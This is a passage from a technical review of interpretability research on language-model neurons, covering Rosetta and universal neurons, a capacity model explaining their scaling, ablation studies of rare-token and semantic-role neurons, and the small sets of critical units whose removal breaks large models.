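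Some universal neurons might help when a typo leaves a stray letter as its own token, though Gurnee and colleagues did not test misspelled text. The most common type of universal neuron, found mostly in the first two layers, responded to one particular word or part of a word. A subgroup responded most strongly to a single letter standing alone as a token, and less strongly to tokens that begin with that letter. Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters.

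Many universal neurons also had near duplicates in the same model, which could compensate when one of them was ablated. GPT-2 small had more of this redundancy than GPT-2 medium, so redundancy does not always increase with model size.

In GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, became more common after the midpoint of the network. Near the end, neurons that lower such probabilities outnumbered them. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern, so these neurons seem to keep their relative positions as models grow, even if their number changes.

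OPT raises a different problem for measuring the share of Rosetta neurons, because its activation function outputs exactly zero for any negative input, so a neuron can stay at zero throughout a large body of text. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined such dead neurons in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, using more than 20 million tokens. They also examined n-gram neurons, which respond to particular short sequences of tokens, and positional neurons, which respond to a token's position in the text.

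A dead neuron's activation doesn't vary, so it can't correlate with another neuron's. It therefore can't be a Rosetta neuron, but it still counts towards the model's total. If larger models had a higher proportion of dead neurons, their share of Rosetta neurons would fall for that reason alone. Counting only active neurons in the total would remove this effect.

### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a mathematical model of superposition, in which features compete for a network's N neurons. They rank the features by importance, meaning how much a clear representation of each would reduce the network's loss, and assume that importance falls as a power of the rank r:

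wᵣ ∝ r^(−β), with β > 1

If β is 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.

The isolation of a feature, sᵣ, measures how cleanly one neuron represents it. It is the variance that the feature contributes to its best neuron, divided by all the other variance in that neuron. A value of 3 means that three quarters of the neuron's variance comes from the feature.

Isolating a feature has diminishing returns. Dravid and colleagues treat the neuron as a noisy measurement of the feature, which makes the benefit proportional to wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ). Raising sᵣ from 0 to 1 therefore adds as much benefit as raising it from 1 to 3, or from 3 to 7.

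The network also has a limited budget for isolation:

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … ≤ κN

κ is a constant. The limit grows in proportion to N because Dravid and colleagues assume that the total variance of the activations does, and that every neuron has a fixed minimum of noise.

The best allocation gives the same marginal benefit to every feature that receives any isolation. If it did not, moving some isolation from one feature to another would help. The marginal benefit is wᵣ / (1 + sᵣ), and setting this equal to a constant gives

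sᵣ = (r₀ / r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and 0 for the rest

r₀ follows from the total isolation of all features, which must equal κN. For large networks, this total is roughly proportional to r₀^β, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β).

A neuron dominated by one feature should have a counterpart in another network trained on similar data. A neuron that mixes many minor features probably won't, because the other network is likely to mix them differently. Dravid and colleagues therefore count a feature as having a Rosetta neuron if its isolation is at least some threshold τ. The lowest-ranked such feature has rank r₀ / (1 + τ)^(1/β), a fixed fraction of r₀, so the number of Rosetta neurons also grows as N^(1/β).

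For example, let β be 2 and τ be 3. If r₀ is 100, the first 50 features have Rosetta neurons, and the isolation of all features adds up to about 16,250. If r₀ is 200, the first 100 features have Rosetta neurons and the sum is about 65,400. The second network needs four times the budget, and so four times as many neurons, to get twice as many Rosetta neurons.

The same example shows why Rosetta neurons should become more selective with size. The isolation of the tenth feature rises from 99 to 399, and the average over all features with Rosetta neurons doubles, from about 324 to 653. The average isolation of the remaining features falls, because their number grows faster than the isolation available to them. Dravid and colleagues call this growing difference between the two groups the Neuron Polarization Effect.

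### Which assumptions produce the result

The share falls only if β is greater than 1. If β were less than 1, the budget would be enough to isolate a constant share of features, and the number of Rosetta neurons would grow in proportion to N. The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2, but Dravid and colleagues did not measure β independently. The theory could fit any exponent between 0 and 1, so its agreement with the counts is weak support.

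The exact exponent also depends on the benefit of isolation growing logarithmically and the budget growing linearly with N. If either grew as a square root instead, the exponent would halve and the count would grow as N^(1/(2β)). The result also requires that a larger network always has more features to isolate, and that separately trained networks rank those features in about the same order.

The optimal allocation also seems unrealistic, because in the example it gives the most important feature about 60 per cent of all the isolation at either size. Training may not find the optimal allocation, and Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived the result from how networks learn.

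In a test of the theory with simulated neurons, the matching procedure recovered exponents close to 1/β. However, the simulated features were given the isolation values that the theory predicts, so the test shows that the procedure can detect such a pattern if it exists, but not that real networks allocate their neurons this way.

### More selective, and more often about code

Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity in language models by calculating how similar the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream is to the output embedding of every token in the vocabulary. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is 0 for a normal distribution and high when a few values lie far from the rest. A neuron that strongly promotes "swan" and "cygnet" but hardly affects other tokens would have high excess kurtosis.

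The average for Rosetta neurons rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen 2.5, while the average for other neurons stayed near zero. For image models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron shared a visual feature. The proportion of neurons that passed this test rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others.

Part of the rise in selectivity could come from the matching procedure. In a larger model, more neurons are candidates for each best match. Neurons with a distinctive activity pattern are more likely to be matched, so having more candidates could raise the average selectivity of the matched neurons even if no neuron became more selective. One test would be to match random subsets of the large model's neurons, each with as many neurons as the small model has. If the matched neurons were still more selective, the larger number of candidates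 would not be the explanation.

Kurtosis also measures only a neuron's direct effect on the predicted token. A neuron in an early layer could respond to a single feature, such as a misspelled word, and pass this information to later layers, but it would score near zero if it didn't favour any output token. The average could also change if Rosetta neurons occur at different depths in different models. They were more concentrated in the early layers in Pythia 6.9B than in some other sizes, and Dravid and colleagues found no consistent distribution over depth.

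The kinds of text that activate Rosetta neurons also changed with model size. For each neuron, Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages from the Pile that activated it most and grouped them into categories by source. They then divided each category's share of these passages by its share of all tokens. Code makes up 12 per cent of the tokens, so a ratio of 2 would mean that 24 per cent of the top passages were code.

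The values for code and mathematics rose with model size in both Pythia and Qwen 2.5, while those for general prose and conversation fell in Pythia. Random samples of other neurons showed no such shift. Every Pythia model had the same training data, so the larger ones had not simply been trained on more code. The capacity model predicts this kind of change because it holds that less common features become isolated only once a network is large enough.

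The mathematics category, though, consists only of DM Mathematics, a collection of automatically generated exercises that makes up 3 per cent of the tokens. Scientific papers from arXiv count as formal text, even if they are full of equations. The change may therefore reflect the repetitive format of the exercises more than mathematics in general.

Typos were not one of the categories studied. If recognising misspelled words is one of the features that compete for neurons, the theory predicts that larger models should represent it more cleanly. Typo neurons should then become more specialised as models grow, but Tsuji and colleagues found no consistent change with size in how much more removing these neurons hurt performance on misspelled text than on clean text.

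### One neuron for JavaScript

A single Rosetta neuron can be selective enough to sort data. Earlier work looked for neurons that respond to one human language. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probing, which trains a classifier on the activations of only a few neurons to detect a chosen feature, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers have to choose a feature before they can probe for it, but they can match neurons between models without a list of features.

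Dravid and colleagues took a neuron in layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B that responded to JavaScript in the Pile and tested it on CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages. About 6 per cent of the collection is JavaScript. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and selected from the top until they had 16 million tokens, the size of the JavaScript part. They repeated this with a neuron from the same layer that also responded to JavaScript but had no match in another model.

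They scored each selection by F1, which combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions that were selected. They also trained GPT-2 1.5B further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code, where lower is better.

| Further training data | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
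| Selected by the unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Selected by the Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All JavaScript functions | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The Rosetta neuron recovered nearly all the JavaScript functions, and training on them worked as well as training on the correctly labelled set. Dravid and colleagues had chosen both neurons using only the Pile, so they did not tune the choice to the test. But they compared only one neuron of each type, and the unmatched one tended to select PHP, another language used for websites. This comparison can't show how selective most Rosetta neurons are.

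The experiment also covers only one model size. A smaller Pythia model might have an equally good JavaScript neuron or need several neurons to tell JavaScript from PHP. Repeating the selection with the best neuron from each size would test the link between size and selectivity more directly than average kurtosis does.

### Selectivity without ablation

A neuron could identify JavaScript almost perfectly and still be unnecessary for predicting it, because other neurons may carry the same information. Dravid and colleagues use "ablation" in their appendices to mean changing the amount of data or the matching rule, and the appendices include no experiment that removes neurons. Testing whether a model depends on a neuron requires removing it, which other researchers have tried with neurons for rare words and with small sets of critical neurons. For the JavaScript neuron, that would mean setting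 it to its average activation and comparing the loss on JavaScript with the loss on other code.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) did remove shared neurons, but only in GPT-2 small. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, they compared five copies of the model trained from different random starts, at three points in training. They used the same threshold of 0.5 as Gurnee and colleagues, and found that about 5 per cent of neurons were universal. Setting these to zero raised the loss and changed the predictions much more than zeroing non-universal neurons. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer.

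The control result is hard to believe as described. Nandan and colleagues write that removing all non-universal neurons caused only minimal change, but those are about 95 per cent of the neurons in the model's MLPs. Either GPT-2 small hardly uses them, which would be remarkable, or the control removed fewer neurons than the description suggests. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have larger weights, so a better control would match the size of the disturbance as well as the number of neurons.

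Repeating the experiment in several Pythia sizes would show whether dependence on shared neurons rises or falls as their share shrinks. The test would need to measure the damage both per neuron and for the whole set, since the set could matter more in a larger model simply because the set contains more neurons.

A forum post, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, compares GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B on both selectivity and ablation. It examines features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe a vector from the residual stream as a combination of a few features from a long list. The post looks for specialist features, which respond mainly to one category of text in one form, such as mathematics in symbols.

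The specialist features were somewhat more selective in Gemma than in GPT-2. The gap between a feature's average activation on its own category and on other text was 7.2 standard deviations in Gemma and 5.1 in GPT-2. A few categories accounted for most of the difference. Most specialist features in both models responded more to the form of a text than to its topic, so the same sum written in symbols and in words usually activated different features.

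Setting specialist features to zero did not have consistently larger effects in Gemma than in GPT-2. On mathematics, it changed the output in 2 of 12 conditions in Gemma and 4 of 12 in GPT-2. On other text, it did so in 4 of 32 conditions in Gemma and 3 of 32 in GPT-2. The effects also varied widely between categories. Zeroing a feature for Spanish in layer 37 of Gemma changed about 91 per cent of the answers, and zeroing one for German in layer 10 of GPT-2 changed about 58 per cent. Zeroing features for formal English changed almost none in either model.

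The comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the two models come from different developers and each has its own autoencoders. In both models, a feature also counted as active only if its activation was at least 5. If activations are generally larger in Gemma, its features reach that threshold more easily, and the two sets of specialist features are not equivalent.

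## What happens when neurons for rare words or sentence roles are removed

Rare words and typos pose much the same difficulty for a language model, because its training data contains few examples of either. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) looked for neurons that help GPT-2 and Pythia models predict rare tokens, and ablated them one at a time. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) ablated groups of neurons that respond to a role in the sentence, such as who performs an action. Removing the neurons for the performer did less damage in larger models. *Emergent Specialization* doesn't show how model size affects the removal of rare-token neurons, because it gives no figures for their influence at each size and doesn't ablate the whole group.

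### One neuron at a time in the last layer

Liu and colleagues took their method from Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). It applies mean ablation to one neuron in the last MLP layer and measures how much the model's loss changes:

x̃ = x + (n̄ᵢ − nᵢ) wᵢ

influence of neuron i = average over tokens of | loss(x̃) − loss(x) |

Here x is the residual stream after the last layer, nᵢ is the neuron's activation, n̄ᵢ is its average, and wᵢ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the token that came next. If ablating a neuron halves the probability of "cygnet", the loss on that token rises by 0.69. Liu and colleagues analysed only the rare tokens among 25,088 drawn from C4, a large collection of web text.

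Only a rescaling step and the output matrix follow the last MLP layer, so no later layer can make up for a removed neuron, which helps when comparing models of different sizes. But neurons this late can only adjust the prediction, so the results are about producing rare words. They would not include a neuron that helps an early layer recognise "youneg".

Like Garg and Beck's patching effect, this measure ignores the direction of the change. A neuron whose removal raises the loss by 0.1 on half the tokens and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half gets the same score as one whose removal raises it by 0.1 on every token.

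The definition of "rare" changed between papers. In the May 2025 paper, a rare token was a correctly spelled English word in the lower half of the frequency distribution, which probably excluded most of the fragments that typos create. In *Distributed Specialization* (September 2025), Liu, Wang and Li dropped the rarest tokens because the results for these tokens were erratic, then treated the remaining tokens below the 15th percentile as rare and the others as common. They write that other thresholds gave similar patterns.

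### A few strong neurons and many weak ones

The May paper divides the 4,096 neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia 410M into three groups by influence. The most influential 1.7 per cent (roughly 70 neurons) form what the authors call a plateau. The influence of the next 11 per cent or so (roughly 450) follows a power law, and that of the remaining 87.4 per cent (roughly 3,580) falls off even faster.

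In the middle group, influence is proportional to rank^(−κ), so plotting influence against rank on logarithmic scales gives a straight line. The plateau neurons lie above the continuation of that line, on a curve with about the same slope, so the plateau isn't flat despite its name. This curve was absent early in training and developed gradually.

In September, Liu and colleagues added a comparison with common tokens and found no plateau for them. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) reports an exponent κ of 1.84 for common tokens, which means the tenth-ranked neuron has about a seventieth of the influence of the first. Common tokens therefore also depend on a few strong neurons, and rare tokens differ only in that their strongest neurons have more influence than the power law predicts.

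The plateau neurons may not be specific to rare tokens. The authors compared the shapes of two rankings, one for rare tokens and one for common tokens, but did not publish the same neuron's influence on both, so one neuron could be near the top of both rankings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) includes this kind of test, and reports that ablating GPT-2 neurons selective for the financial sense of "bank" made the model worse at predicting sentences about financial institutions, but not sentences about river banks.

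Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the last layer that would probably score highly without encoding any particular rare word. Some are token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, so removing it would affect the loss on almost all rare tokens. Others are entropy neurons, which change the model's confidence, mostly through the final rescaling, and have little effect on which token ranks first. They separated these effects by repeating the ablation while holding constant either the rescaling or the overall tilt towards common tokens. The same test on the plateau neurons would show how many of them do more than adjust the model's overall tilt towards common or rare words.

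### Whether the influential group grows with the model

Liu and colleagues found the three groups in GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL and in Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They report that the plateau contains around 1 per cent of neurons, but don't give a figure for each model. If that share were constant across models, the number of plateau neurons would grow in proportion to the width of the layer.

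In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu instead describes a clear plateau among the top 15 to 20 neurons in both GPT-2 XL and the Pythia models. In Pythia 410M, that would be 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of the layer, compared with 1.7 per cent in the May paper. If the number stayed at 15 to 20 in every model, the share would fall as the layer widened. For comparison, Rosetta neurons grew in number while their share fell. The two estimates for Pythia 410M differ by a factor of about four, which could easily hide a trend across model sizes.

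Models with more parameters also do not always have wider layers. Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B both have 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer and differ in depth, so comparing their last layers is of little use for learning what happens when a model has more neurons to specialise.

In September, Liu and colleagues nevertheless concluded from indirect evidence that specialisation becomes stronger as models grow. They measured the effective dimension of a group of neurons, which is the number of independent patterns needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance in the group's activity. The effective dimension divided by the number of neurons is close to 1 if the neurons act independently and lower if they tend to act together.

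| Model | Plateau neurons | Random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The difference in coordination between plateau and random neurons widens with model size in both families. The plateau neurons become more coordinated in Pythia but less coordinated in GPT-2, where the difference grows because the random neurons change more. The May paper reports a similar measure for GPT-2 Small, Large and XL, and the difference between influential and random neurons is no larger in XL than in Small.

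The measurements of the neurons' weights have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues estimated an exponent that is lower when a few patterns dominate a group's weights, which they interpret as a sign of specialisation. For neurons that suppress rare tokens, the exponent was 1.57 in GPT-2 Small, 1.84 in Large and 1.68 in XL. For random neurons in the same models, it was 6.74, 8.31 and 9.33. The gap widens with model size almost entirely because the exponent for random neurons rises. Neither measure shows how much the model depends on the neurons.

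### A module or a scattered group

In May, Liu and colleagues compared the plateau neurons to a separate memory system that works in parallel with the rest of the network, much as the hippocampus handles single experiences in one theory of human memory. In September they rejected the idea of a separate module in favour of "distributed specialization", in which the neurons act together but are scattered among the network's other neurons.

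To test whether the plateau neurons are "scattered", the authors checked whether they divide into clusters with similar activity. They couldn't use the neurons' positions because the order of neurons within an MLP layer is arbitrary. They built a network in which each plateau neuron is a point and stronger links join neurons with more closely related activity. They calculated the network's modularity, which is high when links are strong within clusters and weak between them.

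In the September paper, plateau neurons had higher modularity than random ones in all five models, including Pythia 1B (0.39 against 0.17), Pythia 2.8B (0.34 against 0.18) and GPT-2 XL (0.27 against 0.18). (The paper's text assigns the Pythia 1B figures to Pythia 70M.) Only the difference in Pythia 2.8B was statistically significant, and the paper treats this inconsistency as evidence against clusters. But if there were no real difference and the five comparisons were independent, plateau neurons would have higher modularity in all five only once in 32 times.

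*No Clustering, No Routing* supports the conclusion better. Liu used correlations instead of mutual information for the links and found values of 0.07 and 0.11 for two groups of plateau neurons in GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.09 for random neurons. The results for Pythia 410M were equally close.

However, the network contained only plateau neurons, so modularity shows whether they split into smaller clusters, which doesn't answer the original question. Modularity would be low if they all formed one tight module separate from the rest of the layer. The May paper has a more relevant comparison, between links within the group and links to other neurons. In Pythia 410M, the average correlation was 0.052 among suppressing neurons and 0.006 between suppressing and random neurons. In GPT-2 Large, suppressing neurons were no more correlated with each other (0.011) than random neurons were (0.012). The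 correlations are tiny and show no consistent trend with model size.

The researchers also found no attention heads dedicated to the plateau neurons. Removing one selected head changed the neurons' activity about as much as removing a random one. Removing all heads in a layer reduced their activity by 45 to 50 per cent in every model from 774 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied rare tokens at a coarser level than individual neurons, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence, and the team looked for the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that could do this. Rarer tokens needed larger sets. However, connections found with tokens of one frequency also worked for tokens of other frequencies, so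 the difference in structure did not mean that the models processed rare tokens differently. This fits the view that rare tokens are not handled by a separate module, but it does not rule out rare-token neurons, because the study treated each MLP layer as a single unit. The task also did not require the models to know what a rare word means or when to use it.

### Neurons for the roles in a sentence

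In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the agent, the walk is the theme (what the action affects) and the park is the location. Other phrases may give the time or manner. Griffiths and Musolesi trained four models, with 0.4, 3.2, 18.9 and 56.7 million parameters excluding embeddings, on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. They then gave each model a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?", and the model had to mark the answer in the sentence.

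To find role-selective neurons, they recorded the activity of each MLP layer and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation. They kept the patterns that differed clearly between roles and took the five neurons that contributed most to each, up to a limit of 20 neurons per layer. (Another program had labelled the roles of the answers.)

They also calculated a selectivity ratio, which is a neuron's average activation for one role divided by its average over all roles. The highest listed value was 40.7, for an agent neuron in the 3.2-million-parameter model. The ratio can be this high only because activations can be negative, which lets the average over all roles come close to zero, so it does not mean that the neuron responds 40 times as strongly to agents as to other roles.

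The limit of 20 neurons per layer is 3.9 per cent of a layer in the smallest model but 0.65 per cent in the largest. The limit also applies to all roles combined. In the 3.2-million-parameter model, most of the selected neurons were for quantities, so the number for agents may have been small and may have varied with model size.

For the ablation, Griffiths and Musolesi set the weights of one role's neurons to zero, trained the model on the questions, and scored it on questions about that role. This tests whether the model needs those neurons to learn the task, since other neurons can take over during training. They ablated the neurons for agent, time, location and manner, but not those for theme, which accounts for more than half of the questions.

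The table below shows the two roles with the largest effects. The scores before ablation and the numbers of answers are calculated from the published scores. The increments in those scores are consistent with a test of 500 questions, including 104 about agents and 41 about times.

| Parameters | Agent score, before and after | Change in correct answers | Time score, before and after | Change in correct answers |
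|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4M | 2.9%, 0.0% | −3 | 4.9%, 2.4% | −1 |
| 3.2M | 13.5%, 11.5% | −2 | 14.6%, 9.8% | −2 |
| 18.9M | 12.5%, 14.4% | +2 | 24.4%, 22.0% | −1 |
| 56.7M | 9.6%, 24.0% | +15 | 12.2%, 7.3% | −2 |

Removing agent neurons lowered the score slightly in the two smaller models and raised it in the two larger ones, by 14.4 points in the largest. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that these neurons help small models but interfere in large ones. They also conclude that time neurons matter at every size, though removing them changed each model's score by just one or two answers. Removing location neurons changed nothing, and removing manner neurons changed at most one answer.

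Fifteen answers are too many to attribute to the choice of questions, but variation in training could still explain them, because each result is from a single run. In the largest model, removing the neurons for any of the four roles raised the overall score from 5.4 per cent to 11.2 for agent, 10.0 for manner, 6.6 for location and 6.4 for time. It is more likely that the run without ablation went badly than that the neurons for agent and manner both hinder the model. Several runs with and without ablation would show which explanation is right.

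The scores in the ablation experiment are also strangely low. The intact model scored 5.4 per cent, so it could barely do the task before it lost any neurons. In the main experiment, the largest model scored 65.8 per cent after full training on the questions, and even a network with random, untrained layers scored 26.1. Griffiths and Musolesi attribute differences from the main scores to the smaller subset for each role, but that can't explain a low score on all roles together. The scoring may have been stricter, or the training much shorter.

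### Replications in GPT-2 and Pythia

A replication in five models that other developers had trained provides better evidence. Griffiths and Musolesi kept each network fixed, trained a small output layer to mark the answers, and then zeroed the neurons without further training. They repeated this with five random seeds and included random neurons as a control. The table gives the change in the role's score in points, with the standard deviation over seeds.

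| Model | Agent neurons removed | Random control for agent | Time neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 | −3.9 ± 1.6 |
| Pythia 70M | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 | not given |
| Pythia 160M | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 | not given |
| Pythia 410M | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.9 |

Removing agent neurons does much less damage in the larger models of both families, but it does not clearly improve any of them, since a rise of 0.5 points is well within the variation between seeds. The replication therefore supports the idea that these neurons become less important as models grow, but not that they become harmful.

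The decline does not extend to time neurons. In GPT-2, removing them had almost no effect in the smaller model but caused a 3.9-point drop in the larger one. If neurons generally became less specialised with size, both effects would have shrunk.

The limit of 20 neurons per layer might explain part of the decline for agents. If it applied here too, it allowed the removal of up to 120 neurons in Pythia 70M, about 1 per cent of its MLP neurons, and up to 480 in Pythia 410M, about 0.5 per cent. The larger model may therefore have kept a larger share of its agent neurons.

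### The effect of each neuron and of the whole group

A model can depend less on each neuron but just as much on the group. If doubling the size of a model halved the effect of each rare-token neuron but doubled their number, removing all of them might do as much damage as in the smaller model. The rare-token papers measure the effects of single neurons and the role study measures those of groups, so neither can show whether this happens.

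For rare tokens, Liu and colleagues plotted the neurons' influence but did not tabulate it by model size, and they never removed all the plateau neurons together. Kousar and Zia's experiments with image models showed that adding up the effects of removing single neurons would not replace that test. Removing even a small group can have a large effect. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 1.1 per cent of the neurons in a 32-layer model, chosen for their response to grammatical categories, changed the category of the predicted next word in 41.2 per cent of cases, compared with 3.6 per cent for random neurons. The test covers only one model, but repeating it with plateau neurons across the Pythia sizes, on rare and common tokens separately, would give the missing comparison.

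Removing the selected agent neurons clearly has less effect as models grow, as was mostly true of the typo neurons that Tsuji and colleagues removed. The average effect per neuron must have fallen too, unless the selected group became much smaller, but Griffiths and Musolesi do not give its size in each model. Later layers may also have made up for some of the loss.

Griffiths and Musolesi also removed whole attention and MLP layers, one at a time, from their own models and GPT-2, and counted how many layers it took to account for 80 per cent of the total effect on agent questions. The number rose from 2.3 of 4 in their smallest model to 21.3 of 48 in GPT-2 Medium, and they conclude that larger models distribute the processing of agents more widely. This holds for the absolute number of layers, but their share of all layers fell from 58 to 44 per cent. The share would be 80 per cent at any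 size if every layer mattered equally, so the effect became somewhat more concentrated relative to the size of the model.

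## Large models that fail when a handful of neurons is removed

Larger models can still depend on very few units, even if they often cope better with the loss of specialised neurons. The strongest evidence comes from Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), who broke a 72-billion-parameter model by switching off three units in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, they found sets of 3 to 45 units whose removal raised perplexity at least tenfold, and usually far more. The size of these sets shows no steady trend with model size. But these units matter for everything the models do, so they are not specialised.

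### Switching off units until the model breaks

Qin and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp( −average of log P(next token) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3.

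To rank the units, they took a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added random noise to its embeddings 100 times, and measured the average change in each unit's activation. They set the top-ranked unit to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until perplexity was at least ten times its original value.

The resulting number is how far down the ranking they had to go before the model broke, but removing fewer units might have been enough. For Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, they tested this by removing every subset of the four units they had found. In the 1B model, removing any three raised perplexity from 18 to at most 25, while removing all four raised it to 1.6 million. In the 3B model, removing any three raised it from 13 to at most 30, while removing all four raised it to 390,000. Each model therefore needs at least one of its four units, and removing one unit at a time would have shown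 almost no effect.

Most of the critical units are in the first and last layers and belong to the down projection, the matrix W₃ in the formula m = W₃a. Such a unit appears to be an entry of the MLP output m, whereas a neuron as defined earlier is an entry of a. If so, removing one unit deletes everything that the layer's neurons add to one entry of the residual stream.

The paper's claim that three units are a tiny share of 1.1 billion is also doubtful. The published shares imply about 780 million units in Qwen 2.5 32B, which has only about 1.8 million MLP neurons. The counts are safer to compare than the shares.

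### No steady trend with size

The table shows how many units Qin and colleagues removed before each model failed. The DeepSeek models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

| Parameters | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 distilled | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | | 3 | | |
| 1–1.5B | 4 | 11 | 23 | |
| 2–4B | 4 | 5 | | 9 (Gemma 2B), 13 (Phi-3 mini), 13 (Phi-3.5 mini) |
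| 7–8B | 5 | 10 | 3 (from Qwen), 3 (from Llama) | 3 (Gemma 7B) |
| 14B | | 4 | 4 | |
| 32B | | 45 | 28 | |
| 70–72B | 7 | 3 | 3 | |

In Llama 3, the number rises from 4 to 7 as the model becomes about 70 times larger. In Qwen, it is 3 in both the smallest and the largest model but peaks at 45 in the model with 32 billion parameters. The DeepSeek models built on Qwen also have high numbers at 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, so these peaks are probably not random.

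Qwen 32B was also the least affected. Its perplexity rose from 7.4 to 101, and when Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold increase instead of a tenfold one, removing 1,000 units was not enough. Either this model depends less on a few units, or the ranking misses the units it depends on. The 72B model in the same family, however, failed after the removal of three units.

Qin and colleagues then removed the units they had found in the instruction-tuned 70B and 72B models from other versions of those models.

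| Model | Units removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 5.50 | 51,351 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 6.48 | 22,315 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7 | 4.35 | 33,289,073 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7 | 4.25 | 21,410,523 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.54 | 3,850,230 |

The dependence probably arises in pretraining, because the base and tuned versions fail alike. DeepSeek's version of the 70B model broke after losing three units, so the table doesn't show that every Llama version must lose all seven before it fails.

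The difference between Qwen's perplexity, in the tens of thousands, and Llama's, in the millions, is also less meaningful than it looks. Neither broken model could answer a simple question. Qwen produced a mixture of symbols and Chinese characters, and Llama responded to every question with a row of backslashes. Llama's perplexity is far above its vocabulary size, so the broken model does worse than uniform guessing because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens.

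### What the random controls show

As a control, Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 random units from three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters and averaged the results over ten draws. Perplexity rose gradually and stayed far below the values in the table. This shows that most units are dispensable. But if the models really have about a billion units, a draw of 1,000 has about a one-in-a-million chance of including any particular one.

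The controls in small models are more informative because they cover 100 draws and show how much the draws vary. The units here were entries of W₂x, and setting an entry to zero switches off the corresponding neuron.

| Model | Perplexity before | After removing 100 random neurons | After removing 1,000 random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 18.2 | 18.4 ± 0.1 | 20.5 ± 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.9 | 18.3 ± 1.2 | 113 ± 191 |
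| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.5 | 13.8 ± 1.0 | 24.7 ± 19.0 |

The standard deviation of 191 for Llama 1B means that some draws did far more damage than others. For instance, the same average and spread would arise if one draw in five raised perplexity to about 500 and the rest had almost no effect. Removing the 1,000 highest-ranked units from parts of the MLP other than the down projection raised Llama 3B's perplexity from 13.5 to 498. Qin and colleagues describe the damage outside the down projection as mild, but this 37-fold increase is well above their own threshold for a catastrophic failure.

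### Very large activations

Earlier work suggests why a few units can matter so much. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries of the residual stream can be up to 100,000 times as large as others. In Llama 2 7B, these massive activations occur at entries 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the text.

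A massive activation shrinks the rest of the vector through normalisation. Before each attention or MLP step, models such as Llama divide the residual stream by its root mean square. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries of size 1, so its root mean square is 1. If one entry grows to 1,000, the root mean square rises to about 15.7, and normalisation shrinks the other entries to 0.06. The layer then receives nearly the same vector whatever the token is.

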